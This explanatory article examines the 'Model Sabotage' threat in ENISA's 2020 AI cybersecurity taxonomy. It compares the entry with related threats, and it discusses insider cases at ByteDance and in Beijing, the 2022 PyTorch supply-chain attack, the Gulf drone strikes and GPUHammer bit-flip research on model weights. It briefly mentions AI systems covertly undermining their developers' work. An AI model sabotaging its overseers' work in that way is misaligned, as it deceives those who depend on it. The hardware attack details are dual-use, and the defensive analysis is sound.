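# Model sabotage in ENISA's 2020 threat landscape for artificial intelligence

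## What does ENISA's 2020 report mean by model sabotage?

Model sabotage is one of 74 threats to artificial intelligence (AI) systems listed in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, a December 2020 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The saboteur attacks what a model depends on: the libraries (ready-made code) that developers use to train and run it, the machine learning platforms they use to build and serve it, and the hardware underneath. The report describes the threat in a single sentence, which appears under two headings with slightly different wording. ENISA uses other names for attacks that alter the model itself.

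ENISA, founded in 2004, contributes to EU cybersecurity policy, works on certification schemes for digital products and cooperates with the member states. Its 2020 report is for information only and is not binding. Two editors at the agency, Apostolos Malatras and Georgia Dede, worked with an ad hoc group of 15 experts from companies such as Airbus, AXA and Mastercard, from national authorities such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and from universities and a think tank. Europol, the European Defence Agency and four other bodies took part as observers. According to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches working group on AI cybersecurity*, the group was also to advise the agency on AI cybersecurity more broadly and help it write guidelines.

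The report was meant to provide a common vocabulary. In its announcement, ENISA addressed it to policy makers writing guidance on secure AI, technical experts carrying out risk assessments, and standardisation bodies. The report concentrates on protecting AI systems from attack, with much less on AI as a tool for defenders or criminals. One of the problems ENISA named at the outset, exploitation of the computing infrastructure that powers AI systems, is close to what "Model Sabotage" covers.

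### How ENISA built its list of threats

The method starts from things of value and works towards the ways in which they could fail. ENISA first divided the life of a machine learning system into twelve stages, from the definition of a business goal, through data collection, training and deployment, to maintenance and an assessment of what the system did for the business. It then identified the assets at each stage. An asset is anything that has value to a person or an organisation and therefore needs protection. An annex to the report defines 72 of them, in six classes:

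- data, such as raw data, labelled data sets and training data
- model, which takes in trained models, training algorithms and model parameters
- actors, from data scientists to cloud providers and end users
- processes, such as data labelling and model tuning
- environment/tools, meaning hardware and software such as processors, libraries, machine learning platforms and the cloud
- artefacts, a mixed class that runs from access control lists to model architectures and business models

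Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. ENISA put them in the model class, and libraries and platforms in the environment/tools class.

After identifying the assets, ENISA considered how each might fail, alone or in a group, and treated these failures as threats. The agency and its experts drew on specifications, white papers and research literature, and did not try to evaluate the assumptions in them. They largely postponed checking whether a given system is vulnerable to the threats, which is usually done by looking at existing attacks and which ENISA said requires a specific use case. Each entry in the list is therefore a failure that ENISA and its experts thought possible. ENISA gave no example of "Model Sabotage" and did not estimate its likelihood, so evidence that anyone has done it has to come from actual incidents.

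The threats fall into eight categories, which ENISA took from its general taxonomy of cyber threats: nefarious activity/abuse; eavesdropping, interception and hijacking; physical attacks; unintentional damage; failures or malfunctions; outages; disasters; and legal threats. Two of them, nefarious activity and physical attacks, concern "Model Sabotage". Nefarious activity means malicious acts that aim to steal, alter or destroy a target. Physical attacks aim to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal physical assets such as hardware, or to gain access to them without authorisation. The two definitions overlap, since an attacker who maliciously smashes a server meets both.

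Each entry in the threat annex gives a short description of the threat, the classes of asset it affects, and its impact on three basic security properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody wrongly alters data or systems, and availability means that a system works when people need it. ENISA's figure of 74 threats is hard to reproduce from the annex, which has 96 rows under 72 distinct names. Twenty-one of those names, including "Model Sabotage", appear in more than one category.

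### The wording of the two listings

Under "Nefarious activity/abuse", ENISA describes model sabotage as "exploitation or physical damage of libraries and machine learning platforms" that host or supply AI services and systems. Under "Physical attacks", it uses nearly the same description, but the target is the hardware that hosts those libraries and platforms.

| | "Model Sabotage" under "Nefarious activity/abuse" | "Model Sabotage" under "Physical attacks" |
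|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits or damages | Libraries and machine learning platforms | Hardware that hosts libraries and machine learning platforms |
| Impact | Availability and integrity | Availability |
| Affected assets | Environment/tools, model | Environment/tools, model |

ENISA's wording is loose in places. A library is code, which can be physically damaged only by damaging the machine that stores it. ENISA's own examples of libraries are all software (Keras, Scikit-learn and Apache Spark's machine learning library), and it defines a machine learning platform as a set of tools, libraries and resources for developing applications. The words "physical damage" therefore add little to the listing under "Nefarious activity/abuse". The most sensible reading is that this listing concerns attacks through software and the one under "Physical attacks" concerns attacks on machines.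 ENISA does not say this, but it fits the impacts ENISA assigned. Malicious code in a library can affect both availability and integrity by making a model stop or return wrong answers, whereas a wrecked server returns no answers.

That explanation fits destruction better than tampering. An attacker could alter a machine so that it keeps running but computes wrongly, which would be a loss of integrity. The sentence under "Physical attacks" includes "exploitation" as well as damage, and ENISA's definition of the whole category includes altering physical assets. Yet the agency listed only availability as the impact. Either it had destruction in mind, or it overlooked this kind of tampering. Its entry on "Compromise of model frameworks" mentions attacks at the hardware and firmware level and does list integrity.

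The assets at risk span the whole life cycle of an AI system. ENISA places libraries in the stages from data exploration to model tuning, machine learning platforms in those stages as well as deployment and maintenance, and processors in every stage. Sabotage in this sense can therefore happen before a model is finished, even while a developer is still preparing data.

ENISA calls the threat nefarious in both listings, so accidents, such as a library failing because someone configured it badly, belong elsewhere in the taxonomy. Neither listing names an attacker, although some other entries do. "Insider threat", for example, concerns AI designers and developers who deliberately expose data and models, perhaps for revenge or extortion. ENISA's general list of people who may wish to harm AI systems includes cybercriminals, company insiders, states, terrorists, hacktivists, unskilled attackers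 with ready-made scripts, and business competitors. ENISA did not use "sabotage" to mean harmful acts by an AI system itself, such as covertly undermining the work its developers give it, although AI safety researchers now also use the word that way.

### Parameters belong to other entries

ENISA's description of "Model Sabotage" does not mention parameters. It covers exploiting or damaging libraries, platforms and hardware, all of which ENISA placed outside the model class. The wording therefore does not cover changing the weights in a file without touching any library, platform or machine.

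ENISA had other entries for attacks on the model, and five of them come closest to what a reader might expect from the name:

- "ML Model integrity manipulation" covers making a model deliver outputs that its internal parameters did not generate, or outputs that are plainly biased or useless, such as a constant.
- "Model poisoning" covers the replacement of a legitimate model file by a poisoned one, for instance through a weakness at a cloud provider. The US standards body NIST uses the same term for directly modifying a model.
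- "Model backdoors" concerns models that an organisation obtains from a third party and adapts to its own needs. A hidden flaw in the original can expose the adapted model's inner workings, change how it operates or degrade its performance.
- "Misclassification based on adversarial examples" covers forcing a model into wrong results, either by manipulating its parameters or by feeding it adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice.
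- "Compromising AI inference's correctness - data" is mainly about manipulated data and labels, but its description ends with the modification of model parameters.

Only the last two entries explicitly mention a change to parameters. Oddly, ENISA did not list the model as an affected asset for either of them. It listed actors and processes for the misclassification entry, and data for the entry on correctness. ENISA did list the model as an affected asset for "Model Sabotage", but the text of that entry does not mention parameters.

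The column of affected assets provides the best argument for the wider reading, but it records where harm may arrive, while the description records what the attacker does. The column includes models, and ENISA's model class includes parameters, so perhaps ENISA did mean to cover tampering with them. But an attack on one asset can easily harm another. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide to AI security from an open community of software security specialists, warns that malicious components in a development environment, including data-processing libraries and the training framework itself, could gain access to training data or model parameters. An attacker who compromises such a library may well end up changing the weights, and the attack would still count as model sabotage in ENISA's sense because it began with the library. ENISA lists integrity among the impacts, which leaves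 room for this consequence, but changing the weights by some other route remains outside the entry.

### Overlap with neighbouring entries

Model sabotage is fairly clearly distinct from attacks on parameters, but not from other attacks on infrastructure. Four other entries in ENISA's annex are very similar to "Model Sabotage".

| Entry | Category | What happens | Impact | Affected assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
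| "Sabotage" | Nefarious activity/abuse; physical attacks | Someone destroys or maliciously affects the IT infrastructure that supports AI systems | Availability | Environment/tools |
| "Compromise of model frameworks" | Nefarious activity/abuse; unintentional damage; failures or malfunctions | The software, firmware and hardware for training and deploying a model fail through misconfiguration or give attackers extra openings | Integrity and availability; integrity alone under failures | Artefacts, environment/tools |
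| "Unauthorized access to models' code" | Nefarious activity/abuse | Someone manipulates libraries and platforms to inject code that exploits users' models and reaches their data sets | Confidentiality and integrity | Environment/tools, model |
| "Infrastructure/system physical attacks" | Physical attacks | Someone attacks, dismantles or destroys the infrastructure behind AI systems | Availability | Environment/tools |

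If an intruder destroyed the servers on which a hospital trains a diagnostic model, the attack would fit ENISA's "Model Sabotage", "Sabotage" and "Infrastructure/system physical attacks", which all have the same impact. The only formal difference is that ENISA counts the model as an affected asset for "Model Sabotage" but not for the other two. ENISA does not explain why destroying supporting infrastructure would spare the model in those two cases.

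Suppose an attacker hides malicious code in a popular library. This is exploitation of a library, so "Model Sabotage" applies. So does "Compromise of model frameworks", whose description under "Nefarious activity/abuse" mentions backdoors in libraries. "Unauthorized access to models' code" also applies if the malicious code targets the users' models and data. In this case the impacts help to tell the entries apart, because confidentiality is listed only for unauthorised access. This suggests that ENISA was thinking there of an attacker who wants to get at something, and under "Model Sabotage" of one who wants to break or corrupt something. An attacker who wants both would come under both entries.

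This overlap can cause errors when the list is used for its intended purpose. A risk assessor who goes through the annex row by row could count one attack on a data centre three times, or record it under one heading and miss what a colleague recorded under another. *Security Threat Modeling for AI Based System Architecture* makes a broader criticism of security frameworks for machine learning, including those from ENISA, NIST and Microsoft. It describes them as separate initiatives that have little consistency between them and are hard to apply without considerable knowledge of the field.

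ENISA explains that some threats appear in more than one category because, for example, they can arise both as unintended damage and as nefarious activity. The report covers threats specific to AI and only briefly discusses threats to cloud infrastructure, communication networks and the sensors that collect data. For a full risk assessment, ENISA advises readers to also use its other threat landscapes, which cover those areas.

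The explanation fits an entry such as "Compromise of model frameworks", which can result from malice, mistake or malfunction. It does not fit "Model Sabotage", because both of its listings describe deliberate acts, which differ in the means of attack. "Model Sabotage" and "Sabotage" are the only two names that appear under both "Nefarious activity/abuse" and "Physical attacks". For "Sabotage", the wording and the impact are also identical in both places.

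OWASP's guide suggests a better justification for the double listing. It lists model theft in three places, according to whether the thief takes the model from a live system, takes it from the engineering environment or reconstructs it by using the system. OWASP separates them because each kind of attack needs different defences, even where the harm is similar. The same reasoning would support listing "Model Sabotage" twice, since checking the origin of a library and locking a server room are different jobs done by different people. ENISA did not make this argument, and its 2020 report does not match defences to threats.

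Neither reply addresses the overlap between entries with different names. The method is the most likely cause, because when analysts ask asset by asset what could go wrong, an attack that harms several assets will turn up several times. Libraries, for example, are listed under environment/tools and again under artefacts as components of model frameworks. ENISA called the mapping of assets an ongoing task that would need time to mature.

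Software can make the duplication easier to handle. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool built on ENISA's scheme. The user draws the planned system with 72 symbols, one for each of ENISA's assets, and the tool looks up related threats in ENISA's list and two others. The user then keeps the suggestions that apply. Such a tool sorts threats mostly by the assets they affect, so near-duplicates give the user a little more to read. But two users might keep different entries for the same attack, because the descriptions of "Sabotage" and "Model Sabotage" give them little help in choosing.

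### From integrity and availability to robustness and safety

ENISA rated each threat only for its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, then used general rules to derive possible effects on ten other properties. Three are traditional in cybersecurity: authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny an action they took). The other seven are more relevant to AI: robustness, trustworthiness, safety, transparency, explainability, accountability and the protection of personal data.

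A loss of integrity or availability may reduce safety, because both affect whether a system operates properly. Both listings of "Model Sabotage" therefore carry a possible risk to safety, including the one that affects only availability. For example, if a vehicle relies on a model to recognise obstacles, losing the model's output can be as dangerous as getting incorrect output.

The rule for robustness is less clear. ENISA wrote that robustness may suffer when availability and integrity are affected. If both must be affected, sabotaging a library would threaten robustness but destroying hardware would not. ENISA probably did not mean to require both. Its rule for trustworthiness lists all three basic properties in the same way, but the reason it gives is that a system may be working with corrupted data or underperforming, and either could happen without a breach of confidentiality. If one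 affected property is enough, both kinds of sabotage threaten robustness too.

The listings differ most clearly on authenticity, non-repudiation and accountability, which ENISA tied only to integrity. A corrupted library can leave an operator unable to tell whether a result is genuine or who is responsible for it, whereas a destroyed server does not raise those doubts about existing results.

These rules do not measure how severe an effect would be. An hour-long outage counts as a loss of availability whether it affects a shop's recommendation system or a hospital's diagnostic system. ENISA left the likelihood and severity of threats in particular applications to later sector-by-sector assessments.

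## Has anyone sabotaged a model in this way, and how was it done?

People have done most of what ENISA describes, though the cases rarely match a single entry exactly. A former ByteDance intern admits stopping a colleague's training runs, and a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to prison for deleting his employer's models and training data. Drones damaged cloud data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Someone planted malicious code in a component of the PyTorch library in 2022, but the known harm was data theft. The best evidence that an attacker can ruin a model through its hardware comes from laboratory experiments.

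### Insiders at ByteDance and in Beijing

Tian Keyu was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, from 2021 until August 2024. In an internal notice of November 2024, ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code to attack the training runs of a research project in his team in June and July 2024. According to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance said in the notice that he did so because he was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources.

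Fortune (2024) described Chinese social media posts about a ByteDance trainee who injected code and altered parameters on a group of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, and allegedly caused up to $10 million in damage. Yang (2026) reported that ByteDance called such losses, and the claim that the attack reached 8,000 GPUs, serious exaggerations. The company said that the attack affected only internal research in its commercialisation technology team, not its online services or main large-model projects. ByteDance had a reason to play down a security failure, but it also had a reason to claim its full loss in court, where it asked for 8 million yuan, which TechNode (2024) converted to $1.1 million, plus expenses and a public apology.

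The first-instance court treated the matter as a breach of contract and, according to Yang, ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship wages. ByteDance's appeal was still open in mid-October 2026, as iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) and Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reported.

The extent of the sabotage is still disputed. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian said that he had asked GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the jobs of one fellow intern, whom he accused of taking other people's computing time. He said this happened about five times over ten days and rejected the word "poisoning". On the same day, former colleagues published a much more serious account with five named witnesses, which Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarised. They allege that the sabotage began in March 2024, hit the image-generation experiment LlamaGen and later the video-generation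 project Goku, and ended when someone caught him in the act on 30 July.

The colleagues allege that Tian changed the optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts a model's weights, so that training increased the model's errors. They also say he doubled the size of each adjustment while the logs showed normal values, made whole jobs freeze at random, and changed how the software shuffled the data so that engineers could not reproduce a fault. They say they found the files for this in his personal directory. iFeng looked into three of the witnesses and found that all had been ByteDance interns and two were joint first authors on Goku. This supports the document's authenticity but does not prove the technical claims. By 15 October Tian had not publicly answered the claims in detail, and Huxiu described the document as one side's statement.

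Even by Tian's own account, the case comes close to "Model Sabotage", because he misused a shared training platform to stop someone else's work, which is a loss of availability. The generic "Sabotage" entry would cover that too. If his colleagues are right, he also damaged integrity, and several more entries apply. One of them, "Compromising ML inference's correctness – algorithms", covers attacks on a training algorithm that make a model less accurate.

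The size of each adjustment, which was allegedly changed, is a hyper-parameter, a setting that developers choose rather than one the model learns. In its entry on "Manipulation of model tuning", ENISA wrote that hard-to-detect changes to hyper-parameters "would make an ideal insider attack". ENISA had therefore foreseen something very like this allegation, though under another name. Its "Insider threat" entry fits less well because it describes insiders who expose data and models rather than break them.

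The second insider case was more destructive and led to a criminal conviction. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) described it, citing China's top prosecution office. An engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-made short dramas at a Beijing technology company. In September 2024, after his department had moved to other servers, he used his old login to access the previous servers and ran a command to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later and stopped the command. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material and its own models for generating 3D objects and rendering images. Its training system and the department's research both stopped.

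Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he was making room for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run secretly on the company's computers. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. It also ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

His case fits "Sabotage" better than "Model Sabotage". He misused a computing platform, but what he destroyed was data and models, and none of ENISA's entries under "Nefarious activity/abuse" describes deleting a trained model. If the prosecutors are right about his motive, he wanted the storage space and did not set out to harm the models.

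### A malicious component in PyTorch

PyTorch is one of the most widely used libraries for training and running models. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who used the standard Python installer to install its nightly Linux version, a daily test build, also received a malicious program. PyTorch (2022) traced it to torchtriton, a component that the nightly version needed. Someone had uploaded a package with the same name to the public Python index, and the installer gave the public copy priority over PyTorch's own. PyTorch called this a supply chain attack, meaning an attack through something the victim obtains from others.

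The program collected usernames, network addresses and other system details. The security company Bitdefender reported that it could also read files in the user's home directory, including the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It then sent this data to an outside server. The program ran only when a user's code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*. The developers removed the dependency on 30 December and told users the next day to uninstall the affected version.

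The known harm was data theft. Wiz (2022), another security company, listed the impact as data exfiltration and noted that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. A program that could read a developer's files might well have been able to alter training code too, but the reported one copied information and sent it away.

The closest of ENISA's entries is "Unauthorized access to models' code", because the victims lost confidentiality. However, that entry describes access to models and data sets, while this program targeted system details and personal files. If the incident counted as model sabotage, so would almost any infected package that AI developers use.

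### Drone strikes on cloud data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, confirmed in early March 2026 that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and expected a prolonged recovery (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026) attributed the attacks to Iran and reported that the resulting outages affected banking, payments and other services.

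Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a single site by dividing a region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explained that the strikes in the Emirates disabled two of the three zones at once, and the usual backup arrangements failed. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, but Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that AWS did not confirm direct damage that time.

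There is no good evidence that the attacks targeted AI services. AWS confirmed damage to a general-purpose cloud, which hosts many kinds of software. Iranian state-controlled media linked the Bahrain strike to data centres' support for military and intelligence activities. Analysts interviewed by Kahn connected the attacks with the growing strategic importance of AI, but that is an interpretation of why data centres matter in war and does not show that anyone chose these buildings for the models inside.

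ENISA's wording does not require such an aim. Large cloud sites very probably host some machine learning platforms, so the strikes fit the "Model Sabotage" entry under "Physical attacks", and they caused the loss of availability that ENISA gave as its impact. They fit "Sabotage" and "Infrastructure/system physical attacks" just as well, so calling them "Model Sabotage" adds little. A customer whose model went offline could also classify the event as "3rd party provider failure", which covers cloud providers and which ENISA listed under failures and malfunctions.

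### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

An attacker can also use hardware to make a model give wrong answers while the machine keeps running. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed this with an effect called Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Memory chips store each bit (a 0 or a 1) as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. When a program activates one row very rapidly, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows and flip their bits, even though the program never writes to those cells.

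The researchers tested four sections of the card's memory and found eight bits that they could flip. They used four of these against five image-recognition models that stored each weight in 16 bits. They made 50 attempts for each bit and model, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. The table gives the share of test images that each model labelled correctly before and after a single flip.

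| Model | Before | After a flip in the exponent | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The models chose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. Flipping a single well-chosen bit was enough to make them useless.

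This is because of how computers store such numbers. The 16-bit format works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent that sets the scale, and ten for a fraction that supplies the detail. If E and F are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers, an ordinary positive weight equals 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024). A weight of 0.0625 has E = 11 and F = 0.

| Change to the weight | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Value |
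|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01011 | 0000000000 | 0.0625 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 11011 | 0000000000 | 4096 |
| One fraction bit flipped | 01011 | 0001000000 | 0.0664 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can affect the total more than thousands of normal ones, and later layers carry the error forward. The flip in the fraction changes the same weight by about 6%, which makes almost no difference among millions of others. An attacker who can turn a 0 into a 1 has many suitable targets, because weights are usually small and the highest exponent bit is 0 in any weight below 2.

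The attack works only if the attacker shares the GPU with the victim and can steer the victim's model into a vulnerable part of the memory, and only if the card's error correction is off. Lin and colleagues described this setting as the default on systems of this type. They found no flips on the two other GPUs they tested, an A100 and an RTX 3080, and none of their eight flips hit the crucial bit in models with 32-bit weights.

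NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. ECC stores extra check bits that let the card repair a single flipped bit and detect two. It slowed machine learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. ECC was enough to stop GPUHammer, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more powerful version of the attack. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 in the earlier study. At that rate, two or three flips can fall within the same protected block of memory, where ECC cannot repair them.

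With ECC on, the new attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer by using bit flips that ECC failed to correct. Errors that ECC did not detect were very rare, so an attacker would find it much easier to stop a model on a protected card than to corrupt it quietly. The attack did not work on the newer cards they tested or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA uses in its large data-centre GPUs. The team told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

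### Where the hardware attack crosses ENISA's line

GPUHammer changes a model's parameters by exploiting the hardware that hosts the platform, which "Model Sabotage" covers, but neither listing fits completely. The model stays available but gives wrong answers, which is a loss of integrity. ENISA did not list loss of integrity under "Physical attacks", and the listing that does include it mentions only libraries and platforms. The attacker also never touches the machine, so "physical" describes the target better than the method. "Compromise of model frameworks" is arguably the best match, since it combines hardware-level attacks with a loss of integrity.

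The flip changes the copy of the weight in the GPU's memory but not the stored model file. An operator who checks the file will therefore find nothing wrong, and reloading it will restore the correct value.

In the ByteDance case, according to Huxiu, Tian's former colleagues say that he added noise to the weights of a text encoder, a model that turns written descriptions into numbers. LlamaGen needed this encoder for its training. "Model Sabotage" and "Model poisoning" can both corrupt weights, but ENISA distinguishes them by how the attacker does it. If Tian edited the weights directly, without exploiting a library or damaging a machine, that would fall outside "Model Sabotage" and be closer to "Model poisoning" in ENISA's sense of swapping a model file.

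## What did ENISA and EU law do with the entry afterwards?

ENISA dropped the name "Model Sabotage" and split up the attacks it had covered. In 2021 the agency placed attacks on libraries under a new threat, "Compromise of ML application components" (ML means machine learning), and left attacks on hardware out of its analysis. In 2023 another ENISA report included hardware again, but as a matter of ordinary IT security. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has no equivalent of "Model Sabotage", although it requires the makers of the most powerful models to protect the models' physical infrastructure.

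### From 74 entries to six threats

For *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ENISA and its working group started from the 2020 list and reviewed more than 200 documents on machine learning, about a hundred of which concerned security. They identified six main threats and seven narrower ones. ENISA wrote that all of these relate to the 2020 report, but it did not match them with that report's 74 entries, so readers have to work out from the definitions how "Model Sabotage" fits into the new list.

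| Threat in 2021 | What happens | Narrower threats |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An attacker makes small changes to a model's input that cause large changes in its output | Adversarial examples built with inside knowledge of the model |
| Oracle | An attacker sends a model chosen inputs and studies the outputs to learn about the model or its training data | None |
| Poisoning | An attacker alters the data or the model to change its behaviour in a chosen direction | Changing the labels of training data |
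| Model or data disclosure | Information about the model or its data leaks | Data disclosure; model disclosure |
| Compromise of ML application components | Someone compromises a component or a development tool | None |
| Failure or malfunction of ML application | The application fails, for example because of bad input or a handling error | Human error; denial of service through unsuitable input; staff failing to report an incident |

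"Compromise of ML application components" covers most of what the old entry said about libraries and platforms. ENISA gave the example of an open-source library that developers use to implement an algorithm, and considered the threat possible at every stage from data collection to monitoring. The definition does not mention platforms, but its term "development tool" probably includes those used to train models.

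The new threat is also broader, because ENISA did not tie it to a loss of integrity or availability. It therefore includes data theft through a malicious component, as in the PyTorch incident.

No threat on this list replaces the hardware part of the entry. ENISA stated that it had not analysed threats against supporting infrastructure. The nearest threat is "Failure or malfunction", which ENISA illustrated with an outside hosting company whose service does not meet the customer's needs. The outages after the drone strikes in the Gulf would count as failures in this sense, but no threat on the list would cover the strikes themselves.

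ENISA used the word "sabotage" once in its 2021 threat list, in the definition of poisoning, where sabotaging a model's results is one reason to alter the data or the model. The word now described an aim of attacks on the model itself, which is nearly the reverse of the 2020 usage, where the saboteur attacked what the model depends on. A reader who sees the later definition first could easily assume that "Model Sabotage" means tampering with parameters.

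Poisoning in the 2021 sense is also much wider than ENISA's 2020 "Model poisoning", which meant replacing a model file. Of the acts alleged against the former ByteDance intern Tian Keyu, changing the optimiser would now count as a compromise of a component, and adding noise to a text encoder's weights would count as poisoning.

### The controls ENISA proposed

The 2021 report went further than its predecessor by matching threats with defences. ENISA described 37 security controls and assigned 15 of them to the compromise of components. Eleven of these are standard organisational or technical measures, such as access control and risk analysis. The other four, which ENISA classed as specific to machine learning, include training staff and revealing less about the model. Most of the controls for evasion, by contrast, are specific to machine learning. These choices suggest that ENISA saw the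 compromise of a library largely as a conventional software problem.

The most relevant control is a security check on every component, including third-party libraries and models. For an open-source library, ENISA suggested reviewing the code or looking up publicly known vulnerabilities. Looking up vulnerabilities would not have helped PyTorch's users in December 2022, because the malicious package was new. ENISA also wanted integrity checks on code at all stages and mechanisms to prevent tampering with components, which come closer to what those users needed.

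Access control would have been more useful against the engineer in Beijing who deleted his employer's models. ENISA recommended giving people only the access their role requires, on both the model and the host infrastructure, and putting departing users through a formal process. A similar process for internal moves might have closed the old account he used. Backups, which ENISA included among routine security operations, would have limited the loss.

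Monitoring is less reliable against a skilled insider. ENISA proposed dashboards that would reveal sudden changes in a model's behaviour. If Tian falsified the logs, as his former colleagues allege, a dashboard based on those logs would have shown nothing unusual.

ENISA acknowledged that the controls designed for machine learning lacked in-depth validation and that some of them reduce a model's performance. This matters less for component attacks than for evasion, because most measures against component attacks come from long-established security standards. Someone still has to apply those measures to data science teams, and ENISA noted that security had not been a priority for these teams for many years.

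### Hardware in one layer, models in another

The European Commission then asked ENISA for a broader collection of good practices. Polemi and Praça (2023), in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, wrote that the agency's two earlier studies did not fully cover the infrastructure around AI systems or all parts of the supply chain. They therefore treated an AI system as one asset in an organisation's IT infrastructure, alongside networks, data and ordinary applications.

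The framework has three layers. Layer I uses established security practice to protect the infrastructure that hosts AI systems. Layer II deals with threats specific to AI, and Layer III adds advice for sectors such as health and energy. In Layer II, Polemi and Praça assumed the AI system runs on trusted hardware. They repeated the names of ENISA's eight threat categories from 2020, then went straight to five machine learning threats from the 2021 list, omitting oracle attacks. The word "sabotage" appears again in the definition of poisoning.

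This division separates the two listings of "Model Sabotage". A corrupted library falls under the compromise of components in Layer II, while a wrecked server belongs in Layer I, where the usual rules for protecting a data centre apply. The division also removes some of the duplication in the 2020 list.

An evaluator could already use the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of IT products, to assess a server that hosts AI models. But Polemi and Praça found no comparable evaluation method for building certification schemes for AI products.

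Some evidence suggests that Layer I deserves the attention. Polemi and Praça cited a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks respondents reported concerned IT infrastructure, while only 2.1% reported evasion and 1.4% poisoning. If those percentages refer to all respondents, they represent about three people and two people, which is too few to show how common attacks on models are. Evasion and poisoning may also be harder to notice than a break-in.

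The division's weakness is that some attacks, such as the bit-flipping attack GPUHammer on graphics cards, start in one layer and do their damage in the other. Someone working on Layer II would assume that the card is sound, and someone working on Layer I might see a server running normally, so both might miss that the model has started to give useless answers.

Polemi and Praça intended the layers to work together, and they called for analysis of how threats to machine learning interact with the rest of the infrastructure. They also described draft guidance on AI security testing from ETSI, a European standards body, under which testers must examine an AI component both by itself and in combination with the rest of the system. Such testing would help with a corrupted library, but a test before deployment would not detect a bit flipped later.

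ETSI has also published an AI threat ontology, a structured set of definitions. According to Polemi and Praça, it sets out what counts as an AI threat and how such threats might differ from threats to traditional systems. Both listings of "Model Sabotage" fall between these two categories, because the attack targets ordinary software or hardware and only the victim's use of it involves AI.

Layer I of the framework sorts threats into adversarial, accidental and environmental groups, but the environmental group includes fires and explosions caused by people. A drone strike on a data centre therefore fits both the adversarial group, because of its intent, and the environmental group, because of its form. ENISA had the same problem of one event fitting several labels, though here it occurs outside the AI part of the scheme.

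### AI as a target in ENISA's recent threat reports

For general threats to the hosting infrastructure, the 2023 framework refers readers to ENISA's annual threat landscape. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Its summary presents AI mainly as a tool for attackers and gives an estimate that, by early 2025, AI supported more than 80% of the social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) observed worldwide.

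The summary also lists model poisoning among the techniques that make attackers more effective, but doesn't specify whether the term has ENISA's 2020 meaning or the wider 2021 one. ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU with AI-driven phishing* reported that the edition also treats AI as a new point of exposure.

Insiders were responsible for the clearest sabotage cases in China, but Boutemeur and colleagues attributed only 0.8% of initial intrusions to unauthorised access by insiders. That figure may understate the problem, because ENISA relies mainly on public information, which the team described as incomplete, and a company has little reason to announce that an employee wrecked its experiments.

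ENISA came closer to the library part of the old entry in July 2026, in a note called *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026). The note is mostly about advanced models that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But ENISA also warned that attackers increasingly compromise the AI and software supply chain, for instance through a trusted update or an open-source component. The attacker then starts inside the victim's network and can move on to other systems and steal data.

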